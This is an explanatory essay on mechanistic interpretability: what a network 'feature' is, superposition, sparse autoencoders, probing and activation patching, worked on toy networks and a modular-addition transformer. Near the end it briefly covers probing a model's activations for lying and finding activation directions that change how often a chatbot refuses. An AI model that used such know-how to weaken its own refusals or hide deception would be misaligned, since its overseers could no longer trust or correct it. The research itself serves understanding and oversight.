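His example is the kind of diagram that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to reason about causes. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't use them. With different labels, the same diagram could show how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If we replace the labels with random strings, a computer will run the model exactly as before, but a reader will no longer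 know what it is about.

Wentworth thinks interpretability means connecting a system's internal quantities to things in the world, which a label doesn't do. If a model contains a variable called "tree", someone still has to check whether it reliably represents trees, just as they would for an unlabeled unit in a neural network.

The bank's explanation would likewise be false if the program filled its "missed payments" variable from the wrong column of a database, even though the variable had the right name. The explanation is true only if the variable gets its value from the applicant's record and the program uses that value in its decision. A quantity in a neural network could meet both conditions without having a name.

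Several commenters on Wentworth's post thought its title was too strong. One said that a model with five unlabeled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one with 5,000, though neither a trillion-parameter model nor a quadrillion-parameter one would be easy to interpret. Another objected that in hand-built models someone chooses the meaning of each part in advance and designs the calculation to fit, which is not how machine learning works. A third said that the Unity game engine and RenderMan, Pixar's image-rendering program, may each be too complex for one person to understand, but people designed them and can learn how to extend them.

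The commenters are right about programs people write. A programmer who names a variable usually also writes the lines that fill it, so the name is good evidence of what it holds. A learned model lacks that evidence, whether or not it is a neural network. One commenter noted that a probabilistic model with a billion learned nodes would also be an obvious black box, because nobody would have thought up a billion labels. Ground's contrast therefore holds mainly between systems people design and systems that learn. It leaves open whether a learned system contains quantities that stand for facts.

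### Gavagai

Checking what a quantity stands for may be harder than Wentworth's example suggests. Rémy Demichelis's *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024) compares the problem to one that the philosopher W. V. Quine posed in 1960. A linguist is trying to learn a language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A native speaker points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The linguist can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in that position.

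According to Demichelis, engineers are in the linguist's position when they try to work out what a network is responding to. The network was in the same position during training. If every picture labeled "wolf" also shows snow, nothing in the examples indicates that the label refers to the animal.

Demichelis adds an argument from Wittgenstein. A rule for using a word needs an interpretation before anyone can apply it, and if the interpretation is another rule, that rule needs an interpretation too. People therefore learn words from examples and use. Engineers adopted deep learning because they couldn't write down the rules for recognizing a cat, so he thinks it makes no sense to look for such rules in the finished network. If "neuron 456" has the value 0.42, he says, the number means nothing. He also thinks it makes no sense to ask why a neuron gives a certain result or how that result influences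 a decision.

He still wants researchers to interpret networks as well as they can, because some of these systems discriminate against people and the law requires companies to check for it. But he claims that every interpretation will be partial and leave some ambiguity.

The wolf in the snow is an awkward example for Demichelis, because researchers worked out what the classifier was using. Photographs of a wolf on grass and a husky in snow are enough to separate the two hypotheses. The linguist could make similar progress by covering the rabbit's ears. Quine had harder alternatives in mind, such as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so pointing can't distinguish them. Demichelis would need a case like this, which no test can settle, to show that a question about a network has no answer.

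A question about a single neuron can also make sense when the neuron has no name. For example, when we deleted h2 from network A, we learned how it influences the output.

### A network that stores sixteen sentences

Decades earlier, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built networks to show that a system can store information without having a separate part for each item. They were writing about human beliefs, which we ordinarily treat as separate things that have meanings and can individually cause behavior. For example, a man can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

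We also assume that particular beliefs are responsible for a conclusion. For example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service. Either fact would show that the butler is lying, and we assume that Clouseau used one or both. Ramsey and colleagues call this picture of belief "propositional modularity".

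They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 sentences, ten true and six false. They encoded each sentence as 16 binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the rest. For example, "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for every false one, such as "Fish have legs".

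Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In older models of memory, which store each sentence as a node with labeled links, adding a sentence leaves the rest unchanged. But the two networks differed in many places, and the researchers could not match any of the differences to the extra sentence. Each weight helped encode many sentences, and the information about each sentence was spread across the whole network. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular sentence contributed to a given answer.

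They argued that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought things gave off when they burned, turned out not to exist. They did not claim that memory does work like this, and they called the networks "tiny toys".

One objection was that the sentences might have separate encodings that are hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, making the sentence hard to find by reading the memory. Someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might contain something similar and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such encodings were likely.

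That concession matters because they report no attempt to erase a single sentence, or to find a combination of hidden units that tracked anything. The network's behavior suggests that such a combination may have existed. It correctly answered yes to "Cats have legs" and no to "Cats have scales", although it was trained on neither sentence. The digits for dogs, cats and fish all differ in exactly four places, so the code for cats is no closer to the code for dogs than to the code for fish. The network probably learned to treat cats like dogs from the pattern of true and false sentences, and some combination of its hidden units may have encoded that grouping.

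Other critics suggested that a belief is the activation pattern a sentence produces in the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur", the pattern was (21, 75, 73, 12), which is a definite point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last much longer than activations. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network has an activation pattern only while it processes the input.

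This is a good reply about beliefs, but it doesn't rule out features. Interpretability researchers want to know what a network computes on the way to an output, so a quantity that exists only during that computation still counts as a feature for their purposes.

Ramsey and colleagues also argued against treating a belief as a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They said a network's dispositions are inseparable because they all depend on the same weights, so nobody could say that Clouseau's disposition about the hotel was at work while the one about the train was idle.

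### Beliefs without separate parts

Some philosophers accepted that networks might not contain separate beliefs but denied that this would show that there are no beliefs. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, drew an analogy with quantum physics, which doesn't vindicate our everyday view of medium-sized objects but doesn't show that there are no tables or chairs either. Bogdan (2015) denied that everyday psychology assumes any particular design of the mind. He regarded it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people.

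Chalmers takes a similar view of AI systems. He wants to interpret them by their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, supposing or wanting something to be true. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And a system that represents a war could be predicting the war or aiming for it.

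Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", an automatic record of a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects this work to take decades. To avoid arguments over whether machines have minds, he allows attitudes in a weaker sense, in which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal.

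He says none of this requires a system to be built around beliefs and desires. He mentions Ramsey and colleagues as philosophers who disagree, but thinks we will keep using beliefs to explain one another even if human brains are networks of that kind.

According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents use one or both of two principles. The first says that a state represents cats if it carries information about cats, meaning that it correlates with them under suitable conditions. The second says that it represents cats if the system uses it to direct its behavior towards cats. A unit satisfies both if it becomes active when a picture contains a cat and makes the system talk about cats when someone increases its activity. The information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations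 open.

What a state represents may also depend on the system's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that a different liquid fills its rivers and seas. People there call it "water" and mean their liquid, not ours, even if everything in their heads is the same. If the same is true of AI systems, a researcher would have to study a network's surroundings as well as its internal states to know what those states represent.

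These replies are fairly convincing about beliefs, but they don't help anyone who expects to find the beliefs by opening the box. "This network believes that dogs have fur" could be true of the whole network even if no part of it stores that fact.

### Three ways to deny hidden features

The critics' arguments support three different claims. One is that networks have no features that people would name. Another is that they have no separate features at all. The most radical is that there is no fact about which features a network has.

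Hill's argument mostly supports the claim about names. Her dog classifier might compute definite quantities that each have a definite effect on the output but match no human word. To test this, researchers have to find a quantity that affects the output and see whether a description such as "wet nose" correctly predicts when the quantity is active and what happens when they change it. A single clear success would show that some features have names. Finding out whether most do would take much more work, because researchers would need to know how much of the network's behavior the named features account for.

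A feature can also lack a name only temporarily. If a network found unknown signs of cancer in mammograms, as in Andrea Vedaldi's example, radiologists might learn to recognize the signs and name them.

Ramsey and colleagues claim that there are no separate features. Researchers could show that this is wrong, at least for some networks, by making a change that affects one thing and little else. For example, they might make the network wrong about dogs having fur while it still judges the other fifteen sentences correctly. If every attempt to change one answer disturbed many others, that would support the claim. But failures are weaker evidence than a success, since the researchers may have been changing the wrong combinations of numbers.

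It is also hard to agree on what would disprove the strong feature hypothesis. In an online discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one participant asked what would be evidence against it and suggested a mechanism that works separately but that nobody can explain by directions in activation space. Another thought that ordinary layers of units in language models might already be examples. A participant also remarked that a vague hypothesis is difficult to disprove. A mechanism that nobody can explain by directions would be a problem for the view that features are directions, but it would still be a separate part with its own job, which Ramsey and colleagues said their networks lacked.

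Quine's problem leads to the claim that there is no fact about which features a network has. In a simple case, one set of word vectors for "king" and "queen" lists royalty and sex, another lists their sum and difference, and we can calculate either list from the other. We prefer the first because we have words for royalty and sex, but our vocabulary isn't evidence about the network. The way later steps use the numbers would be a better reason. If one step uses sex alone to choose between "he" and "she", and another uses royalty alone to choose a title, then royalty and sex are the natural list for that network.

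Researchers can look for such uses by intervening on a network, and can check whether different methods produce the same list of features. If the lists kept disagreeing and no intervention favored one of them, it would become plausible that no list is correct, although a better test might still turn up. Agreement would be evidence of a correct list, unless the methods agreed only because they shared an assumption.

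Some choices between descriptions don't matter. In network B, h1 measures how far x1 exceeds x2, which is the same as how far x2 falls short of x1.

Critics who make all three claims about the same network contradict themselves. If a dog classifier has definite features that nobody can name, then it has features, and there is a fact about which ones they are. Evidence that many features lack names would count against the two more radical claims.

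### Whether a black box needs features

The engineering definition of a black box requires only that there be some mechanism inside. The parts of that mechanism don't have to represent anything, and those of the heavy wheel on its spring don't. So a network could still be a black box even if it had no features in any sense.

A network is a white box in the programmers' sense because we can read its numbers, and Hill doesn't need her argument about wet noses to show this. Her argument matters for what people hope to learn from those numbers. Pomerleau wanted to know what his network was thinking, and Ground's applicant wanted to know which criteria she had met. If a network has no meaningful parts, the answers they wanted don't exist, so nobody is hiding them.

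People could still ask how such a network works. The wheel has no meaningful parts either, but its weight, the stiffness of its spring and the drag of the liquid explain how it moves, and an engineer can use them to predict how it will respond to a new push. Nobody has found a comparably short description of how a large language model produces its words.

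## What counts as a feature and how one is tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features without proof that networks contain them. Simon and colleagues describe the working assumptions that many of these researchers informally share. They assume that a network's activations record the state of internal variables, called features. Successive layers transform and combine these features along pathways called circuits, which together carry out an algorithm that people can understand if it is described in a suitable way.

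Network A, one of the two small networks that give the same outputs when each input is 0 or 1, satisfies all of these assumptions. Its hidden unit h1 holds the sum of the inputs, and h2 holds any excess of that sum over 1. The output weights combine the two into the algorithm "add the inputs, then subtract twice any excess over 1". But A is a textbook example with weights chosen to be easy to follow, so it illustrates the assumptions but isn't evidence that large trained networks satisfy them.

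The claims about variables and circuits are hypotheses about a particular network, and researchers can test them by reading and changing its activations. The claim about an algorithm is harder to test because nobody has agreed on what counts as being able to follow one. It could also be false even if the other claims are true, because a network might compute ten million definite variables and combine them in definite ways, yet have no description short enough for a person to use.

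Simon and colleagues also list four narrower assumptions: features correspond to directions in the space of activations, they sit in particular parts of the network, each one matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and complicated computations consist of simpler ones that fit together. Ramsey and colleagues in effect denied the assumption about location when they argued that their network spread every sentence over all its weights. Simon and colleagues hope that a mathematical theory of training will show when each assumption holds, and they consider the definition of a feature an open problem.

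### Concepts that people might be unable to learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles. Scientists can't see either directly, so they propose them to explain what they can see. In their view, an explanation of a network has to match the activations at each step as well as predict the outputs. "Take the difference between the inputs" predicts all four outputs of network A, but it matches the intermediate steps only in network B.

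The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can follow a network's algorithm. In its strong version, people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behavior, provided that the intelligence has some explanatory knowledge and belongs to a suitable complexity class. In its weak version, they can understand most of what is important.

The conjecture is about concepts that a machine has and people lack. People could learn some of these with enough effort, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The unknown signs of cancer in Andrea Vedaldi's mammogram example might be among them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien concepts" if they affect the network's computation but no explanation could convey them to a person. If a network relied heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research could not succeed with it, however good the methods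 were.

They base the principle on a result about computers, that any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. By analogy, people might be able to understand any intelligence of a comparable kind. The analogy is imperfect because simulating a system is not the same as understanding it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and leave it to others to prove or refute. They also do not define the class of complexity it refers to, so nobody can test the strong version yet. The weak version is closer to testable, because they suggest measuring "most" by how much of the variation in a network's behavior the explanations account for. That measure would give little weight to a feature that mattered in only one of a million sentences, even if it mattered a great deal in that sentence. It would also be hard to show that a concept was alien,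 because a concept that nobody has understood yet looks the same as one that nobody ever will understand.

### Four things that researchers call a feature

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find four uses of the word "feature" in mechanistic interpretability. The oldest refers to a single neuron, also called a unit. In network A, h2 would be a feature in this sense. But many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that becomes active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars.

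Others use "feature" for a direction, which is a particular mixture of units. In network B, the sum h1 + h2 is such a feature, and it equals the size of the mismatch between the inputs.

Today, "feature" most often means an entry in a dictionary, a long list of directions that a second network has learned from the activations of the first. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses this technical meaning and leaves open how such entries relate to human concepts. Researchers who study circuits instead use "feature" for a node in a circuit, meaning a part they have found to affect some behavior, together with its connections to other parts.

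A single item can fit all four descriptions, but a claim about one kind of feature may not hold for another. For example, showing that a network's neurons are polysemantic does not show that its directions are.

Researchers have proposed several definitions to capture what these uses have in common. Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. They also offer an alternative definition, in which a feature is anything the network would ideally represent with its own neuron if it had enough neurons. Researchers can't check this second definition directly, because it refers to a larger network that nobody has trained.

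In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature in a way that researchers can apply to the network they have. A feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. They define a concept as any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. They apply this definition inconsistently, since they also describe features as corresponding to concepts that humans can interpret.

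The word "feature" is ambiguous in another way. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers sometimes use it for something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A wet nose is a content, and Robin Hill claimed that a dog classifier need not contain a vehicle for it. Finding out which contents a network represents is a different task from finding out whether the vehicles are neurons, directions or something else.

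### Activations as sums

Most methods for finding features assume that activations add up. If a stands for the list of activations in one layer, the linear model is

a = s1 × d1 + s2 × d2 + … + remainder.

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers with the same length as a. Each s is a strength, a single number that measures how active the feature is for the current input. The remainder is the part of a that the features leave out.

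The word vectors for "king" and "queen" fit this model even in the version where no single number stood for royalty or sex. In that version king was (1, 1) and queen was (2, 0). If the direction for royalty is (1, 1) and the direction for female is (1, −1), then

king = 1 × (1, 1) + 0 × (1, −1)
queen = 1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

and the remainder is zero. The strengths say that both are royal and that only the queen is female.

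The formula by itself is a very weak claim. Every pair of numbers is some combination of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a thousand suitable directions can exactly match any activations in a layer of a thousand units. The formula becomes a hypothesis when researchers add that only a few strengths are above zero for any one input, that a direction stands for the same thing wherever it appears, and that later steps in the network use the strengths.

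The design of networks gives some reason to expect this. Each layer starts with weighted sums of activations, so it can pick out a direction in one step. Bereska and Gavves point out that a more complicated code would take several layers to decode. Language models are usually transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each position in the text. Each component takes the list as input and adds its output to it, so the list at any layer is the starting values plus everything that earlier components have added, as Barez and colleagues explain.

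Some features don't fit the model in its strict form. Bereska and Gavves describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use the circle for calendar arithmetic. The circle needs two dimensions, because a single direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a feature as a geometric structure, which need not be a direction.

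### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by letting directions overlap. Three directions in a plane, spaced evenly like the blades of a fan, are enough to show how it works:

d1 = (1, 0)
d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1 and makes an angle of 120 degrees with the other two. Suppose feature 1 is on with strength 1 and the others are off, so the activations are (1, 0). We read a feature's strength by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others.

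The correct readouts are 1, 0 and 0, so the two values of −0.5 are errors. These errors, which researchers call interference, arise because the directions overlap. Here the rule r, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, turning 1, −0.5, −0.5 into 1, 0, 0.

With more features on, the readouts get worse:

| Features on | Activations | Readouts | After the rule r |
|---|---|---|---|
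| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are on, the correct two show up, but at half strength. When all three are on, their directions cancel out and the layer looks the same as when none are on. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely on together. If the features are independent, two or more will be on in about 3% of cases when each is on a tenth of the time, and in half of cases when each is on half the time.

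Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a small trained network, which Bereska and Gavves describe. The network squeezes a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx
x′ = r(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the directions, and Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns exchanged) reads the features back as in the example above. Training minimizes the squared error for each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. With five features and two hidden units, the network stored more of the features as they became rarer.

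The constant b removes interference that the rule r cannot remove by itself. Five evenly spaced directions are only 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is on, the readouts for its two neighbors are 0.31 instead of negative. Setting b to −0.31 reduces those readouts to zero but also lowers the correct readout from 1 to 0.69.

The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer, so a layer with thousands of units could in principle hold far more features than units, with only slight interference between any two features.

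Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. In the three-direction example, the first unit has an activation of 1 when feature 1 is on and −0.5 when either of the others is, so it responds to all three features. But polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. Bereska and Gavves give two other possible causes. The features might be at right angles to one another but not line up with the units, like royalty and sex in the word vectors. Or the noise that engineers add during training might lead a network to spread each feature over several units, which would make the feature less likely to be lost.

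The hypothesis also suggests an answer to Ramsey and colleagues, who took shared weights as a sign that their network had no separate parts. In the plane, both units help store all three features, but each feature has its own direction, which researchers can read or change.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

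The researchers first choose one layer of the network to study. They run the network on a large amount of text and save the layer's activations. They also decide how many directions the list should have, usually many more than the layer has units.

The autoencoder then takes each saved list of activations, a, and computes a strength for every direction:

s = r(Ea + c)

The weights E and the constants c come from training. The rule r ensures that no strength is negative, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. A second step uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

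a′ = Ds + b

The columns of D are the directions, and b is a constant starting point. The difference between a and a′ is the part the linear model doesn't capture.

Training adjusts E, c, D and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In a common version it is

loss = |a − a′|² + λ × (s1 + s2 + … + sm).

The term |a − a′|² is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it shrinks as the rebuilt activations become more accurate. The rest is a penalty on the total strength, which favors explanations that use few directions. The researchers choose λ to set the balance between accuracy and the penalty. They also keep every direction at a fixed length, because otherwise longer directions with smaller strengths would lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations.

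The three directions at 120 degrees show what the penalty does. The activations (1, 0) equal d1, with strengths 1, 0 and 0. They also equal 2 × d1 + d2 + d3, because d2 + d3 = −d1. Both sums are exact, but the total strength is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so the loss is lower with a single feature on. If the network had really turned on all three features, with strengths 2, 1 and 1, the autoencoder would still turn on just one.

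The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. With only d1 in use, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest when s is 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9 when the true strength is 1.

After training, researchers look at the inputs for which each direction is most active and try to describe what those inputs have in common. If a direction is strongly active mainly in sentences about coffee, they might label it "coffee". The label is a hypothesis, which they can test by checking whether it predicts when the direction will be active in new sentences.

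Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that its results still depend on human theory, because anyone who uses the method has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. A variant called TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, which makes sense only if features with small strengths are seldom important. Earlier mathematical work showed that any method needs some assumption about the factors behind a set of data in order to separate them.

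Joshi and colleagues therefore take a trained sparse autoencoder to show only that a list of directions can rebuild the activations with only a few directions on at a time. Other lists might also do this, and the network may not use this one.

### Carrying information and being used

One philosophical tradition starts from information to explain what makes one thing represent another. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains. But smoke doesn't represent fire the way a fire alarm does, because nothing in the burning building uses the smoke as a signal. David Chalmers's two principles of information and use reflect the same difference.

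The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into tests for language models in 2023. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a researcher can predict the property from them. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. And the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so that if a researcher inserts the pattern when the property is absent, the network behaves as though it were present.

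The requirement that a representation be capable of misrepresenting is the most disputed. Its defenders think that correct representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts almost the same condition on information and a related one on use, but rejects this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. The paper also objects that Harding's claims are less general because she ties each representation to a particular task.

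Williams and colleagues describe a case in which the requirement that a model use the information it encodes changed how researchers worked. Two teams had found that they could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one team titled its paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that this was not enough to establish belief, because nobody had shown that the information affected the model's behavior in a suitable way. Marks and Tegmark later collected new data and changed the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly.

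### Reading networks A and B

Researchers train a probe to test whether activations carry information about a property. They run the network on many inputs, label each input by whether it has the property, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations and predicts that the input has the property if the sum is above a threshold.

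Networks A and B are small enough that we can write the probes ourselves, using the hidden activations we calculated for the four on-off inputs.

In A, h2 is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so a probe for the property "both inputs are on" will always be right if it outputs "yes" whenever h2 is above 0.5. In B, the activations (h1, h2) are (0, 0) both when the two inputs are on and when they are off, so no probe, however complicated, can tell these cases apart.

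Suppose exactly one input is on and we want to know which. We can tell from B's hidden layer, since h1 is larger when x1 is on and h2 is larger when x2 is on. In A, the activations are (1, 0) either way, so they don't distinguish the two cases.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as a way to measure mutual information, which is how much one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the four inputs are equally likely, our uncertainty about whether both are on is about 0.81 bits. A's hidden layer removes all of that uncertainty, while B's removes about 0.31 bits. In B, activations of (0, 1) or (1, 0) tell us that the inputs are not both on, but (0, 0) leaves a 50% chance that they are.

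B's hidden layer therefore carries some information about "both on", but the best possible probe is right on only three of the four inputs. Always answering "no" without looking at the network would do equally well, so a probe's accuracy means little without such a comparison.

The paper also disputes the common advice to prefer simple probes. A more powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present. But processing can't add information about the original input, so a network's deepest layer can't contain more information about a photograph than the photograph itself, and a powerful enough probe could find a dog in the raw pixels. Simple probes are still useful for showing whether the information is in a form that the next layer could easily pick out.

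Powerful probes can also learn the task themselves. Joshi and colleagues discuss a linear probe that could identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, more than 97% of the time. Other researchers then assigned random labels to words and found that similar probes could learn those too, apparently by memorizing them.

A failed probe can also mislead if researchers test for the wrong property. Bereska and Gavves give an example from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. At first, researchers could read the board from the network's activations only with a nonlinear probe, which looked like evidence against the linear model. They had tested whether each piece was black or white. When another team tested whether each piece belonged to the player or the opponent, a linear probe was enough.

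### Changing networks A and B

A probe doesn't change the network, so it can't show whether later steps use the information it detects. To test that, researchers have to intervene. One common method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher could copy in some activations from a run on "The Colosseum is in" and see whether the answer becomes "Rome".

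In network A, h2 perfectly indicates whether both inputs are on, so it seems to be the place to intervene. We can run A on (1, 0), where the output is 1, and copy in activations from its run on (1, 1), where the output is 0. If h2 were the network's whole representation of "both on", copying h2 alone would change the output to 0.

| Copied into the run on (1, 0) | h1 | h2 | Output h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
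| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| h1 and h2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Copying h2 alone gives −1, which A never produces for inputs between 0 and 1. The copied h2 applies the penalty for having both inputs on, but h1 still holds a sum of 1 instead of 2. Copying both units gives the correct output, 0. So h2 indicates whether both inputs are on and affects the output, but it is only part of the cause of A's output in that case.

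That success is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two units make up the entire hidden layer, and copying an entire layer always reproduces the other run's output. Copying also works in network B, even though the probe showed that B has no variable for "both on". Copying (0, 0) from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) changes B's output from 1 to 0. We need both a probe to find out whether the information is there and an intervention to find out whether changing it has the right effect.

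The reverse case, in which information is present but unused, also occurs in B. Its hidden layer shows which input is on, but the output, h1 + h2, is the same whichever input is on. Replacing both units with their average removes this information from the hidden layer but doesn't change the output for any input, because the sum stays the same.

A cruder test, deleting h2 from B, would have given the wrong answer. When only x2 is on, the deletion changes the output because it lowers the sum, but a researcher might conclude that B uses the information about which input was on. Harding makes a related complaint about one popular way of removing information from language models, which she thinks can't distinguish the property researchers have in mind from others that are correlated with it.

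B also shows why Harding ties representation to a task. If we gave the network a second output equal to h1 − h2, that output would use the information about which input was on, even though the hidden layer would be the same.

BERT may be a larger example of a model that contains information it does not use. Joshi and colleagues report that when researchers removed the information that part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

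In a large model, even a successful intervention supports only a limited conclusion. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chatbot's refusals. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations when the model will refuse a request, those activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found the mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention would work against new attempts to trick the model. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that a direction that makes a model refuse may be only one of several structures involved.

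The tests on A and B are relevant to the most radical criticism of features, which is that there is no fact about which ones a network has. B's hidden layer is the same whether both inputs are on or both are off, so nothing B computes from that layer can depend on the difference. B therefore does not represent "both on", whatever method or vocabulary a researcher prefers.

But a researcher can still describe A in more than one way. One description is that it computes the sum of the inputs, h1, and the excess of that sum over 1, h2. Another is that it computes "at least one input is on", which equals h1 − h2, and "both are on", which equals h2. In the second description, the output is the first feature minus the second. Turning on "both are on" then means adding 1 to both units, which takes (1, 0) to (2, 1) and gives the right answer. Each pair of features can be calculated from the other,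 and both predict every output exactly.

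## Evidence that networks contain features

Hand-built examples such as networks A and B can't show what a trained network contains. Some critics claim that a trained network has no features people would name, others that it has no separate features at all, and still others that there is no fact about which features it has. Researchers have since found definite variables inside trained networks, first in very small ones and later in commercial chatbots.

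### Adding numbers around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, with one layer and 512 hidden units, to do modular addition. In modular addition, the count starts again when it passes the end of the clock, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock on a 12-hour clock. Their clock had 113 hours. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of those correctly too.

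The researchers worked out from the weights and activations that the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w is the angle for one step. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the coordinates of the point. To find the point for a + b, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
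sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

We can try them on the 12-hour clock, where one step is 30 degrees. Eight is at 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866. Seven is at 210 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine −0.5. For the sum,

cosine = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0
sine = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90 degrees, which is three steps of 30 degrees, so the answer is 3. Subtracting 12 is unnecessary because a full turn leads back to the same point.

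The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and less for any other. On a single circle with 113 evenly spaced points, an answer that is off by one could score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. Changing the answer by one moves it 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

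Nanda and colleagues tested this account by examining the network and by changing it. They found ten directions in the hidden layer, one cosine and one sine for each circle. The identities predicted 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction. When they deleted everything in the hidden layer except these ten directions, the network's error fell by half. When they deleted only the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

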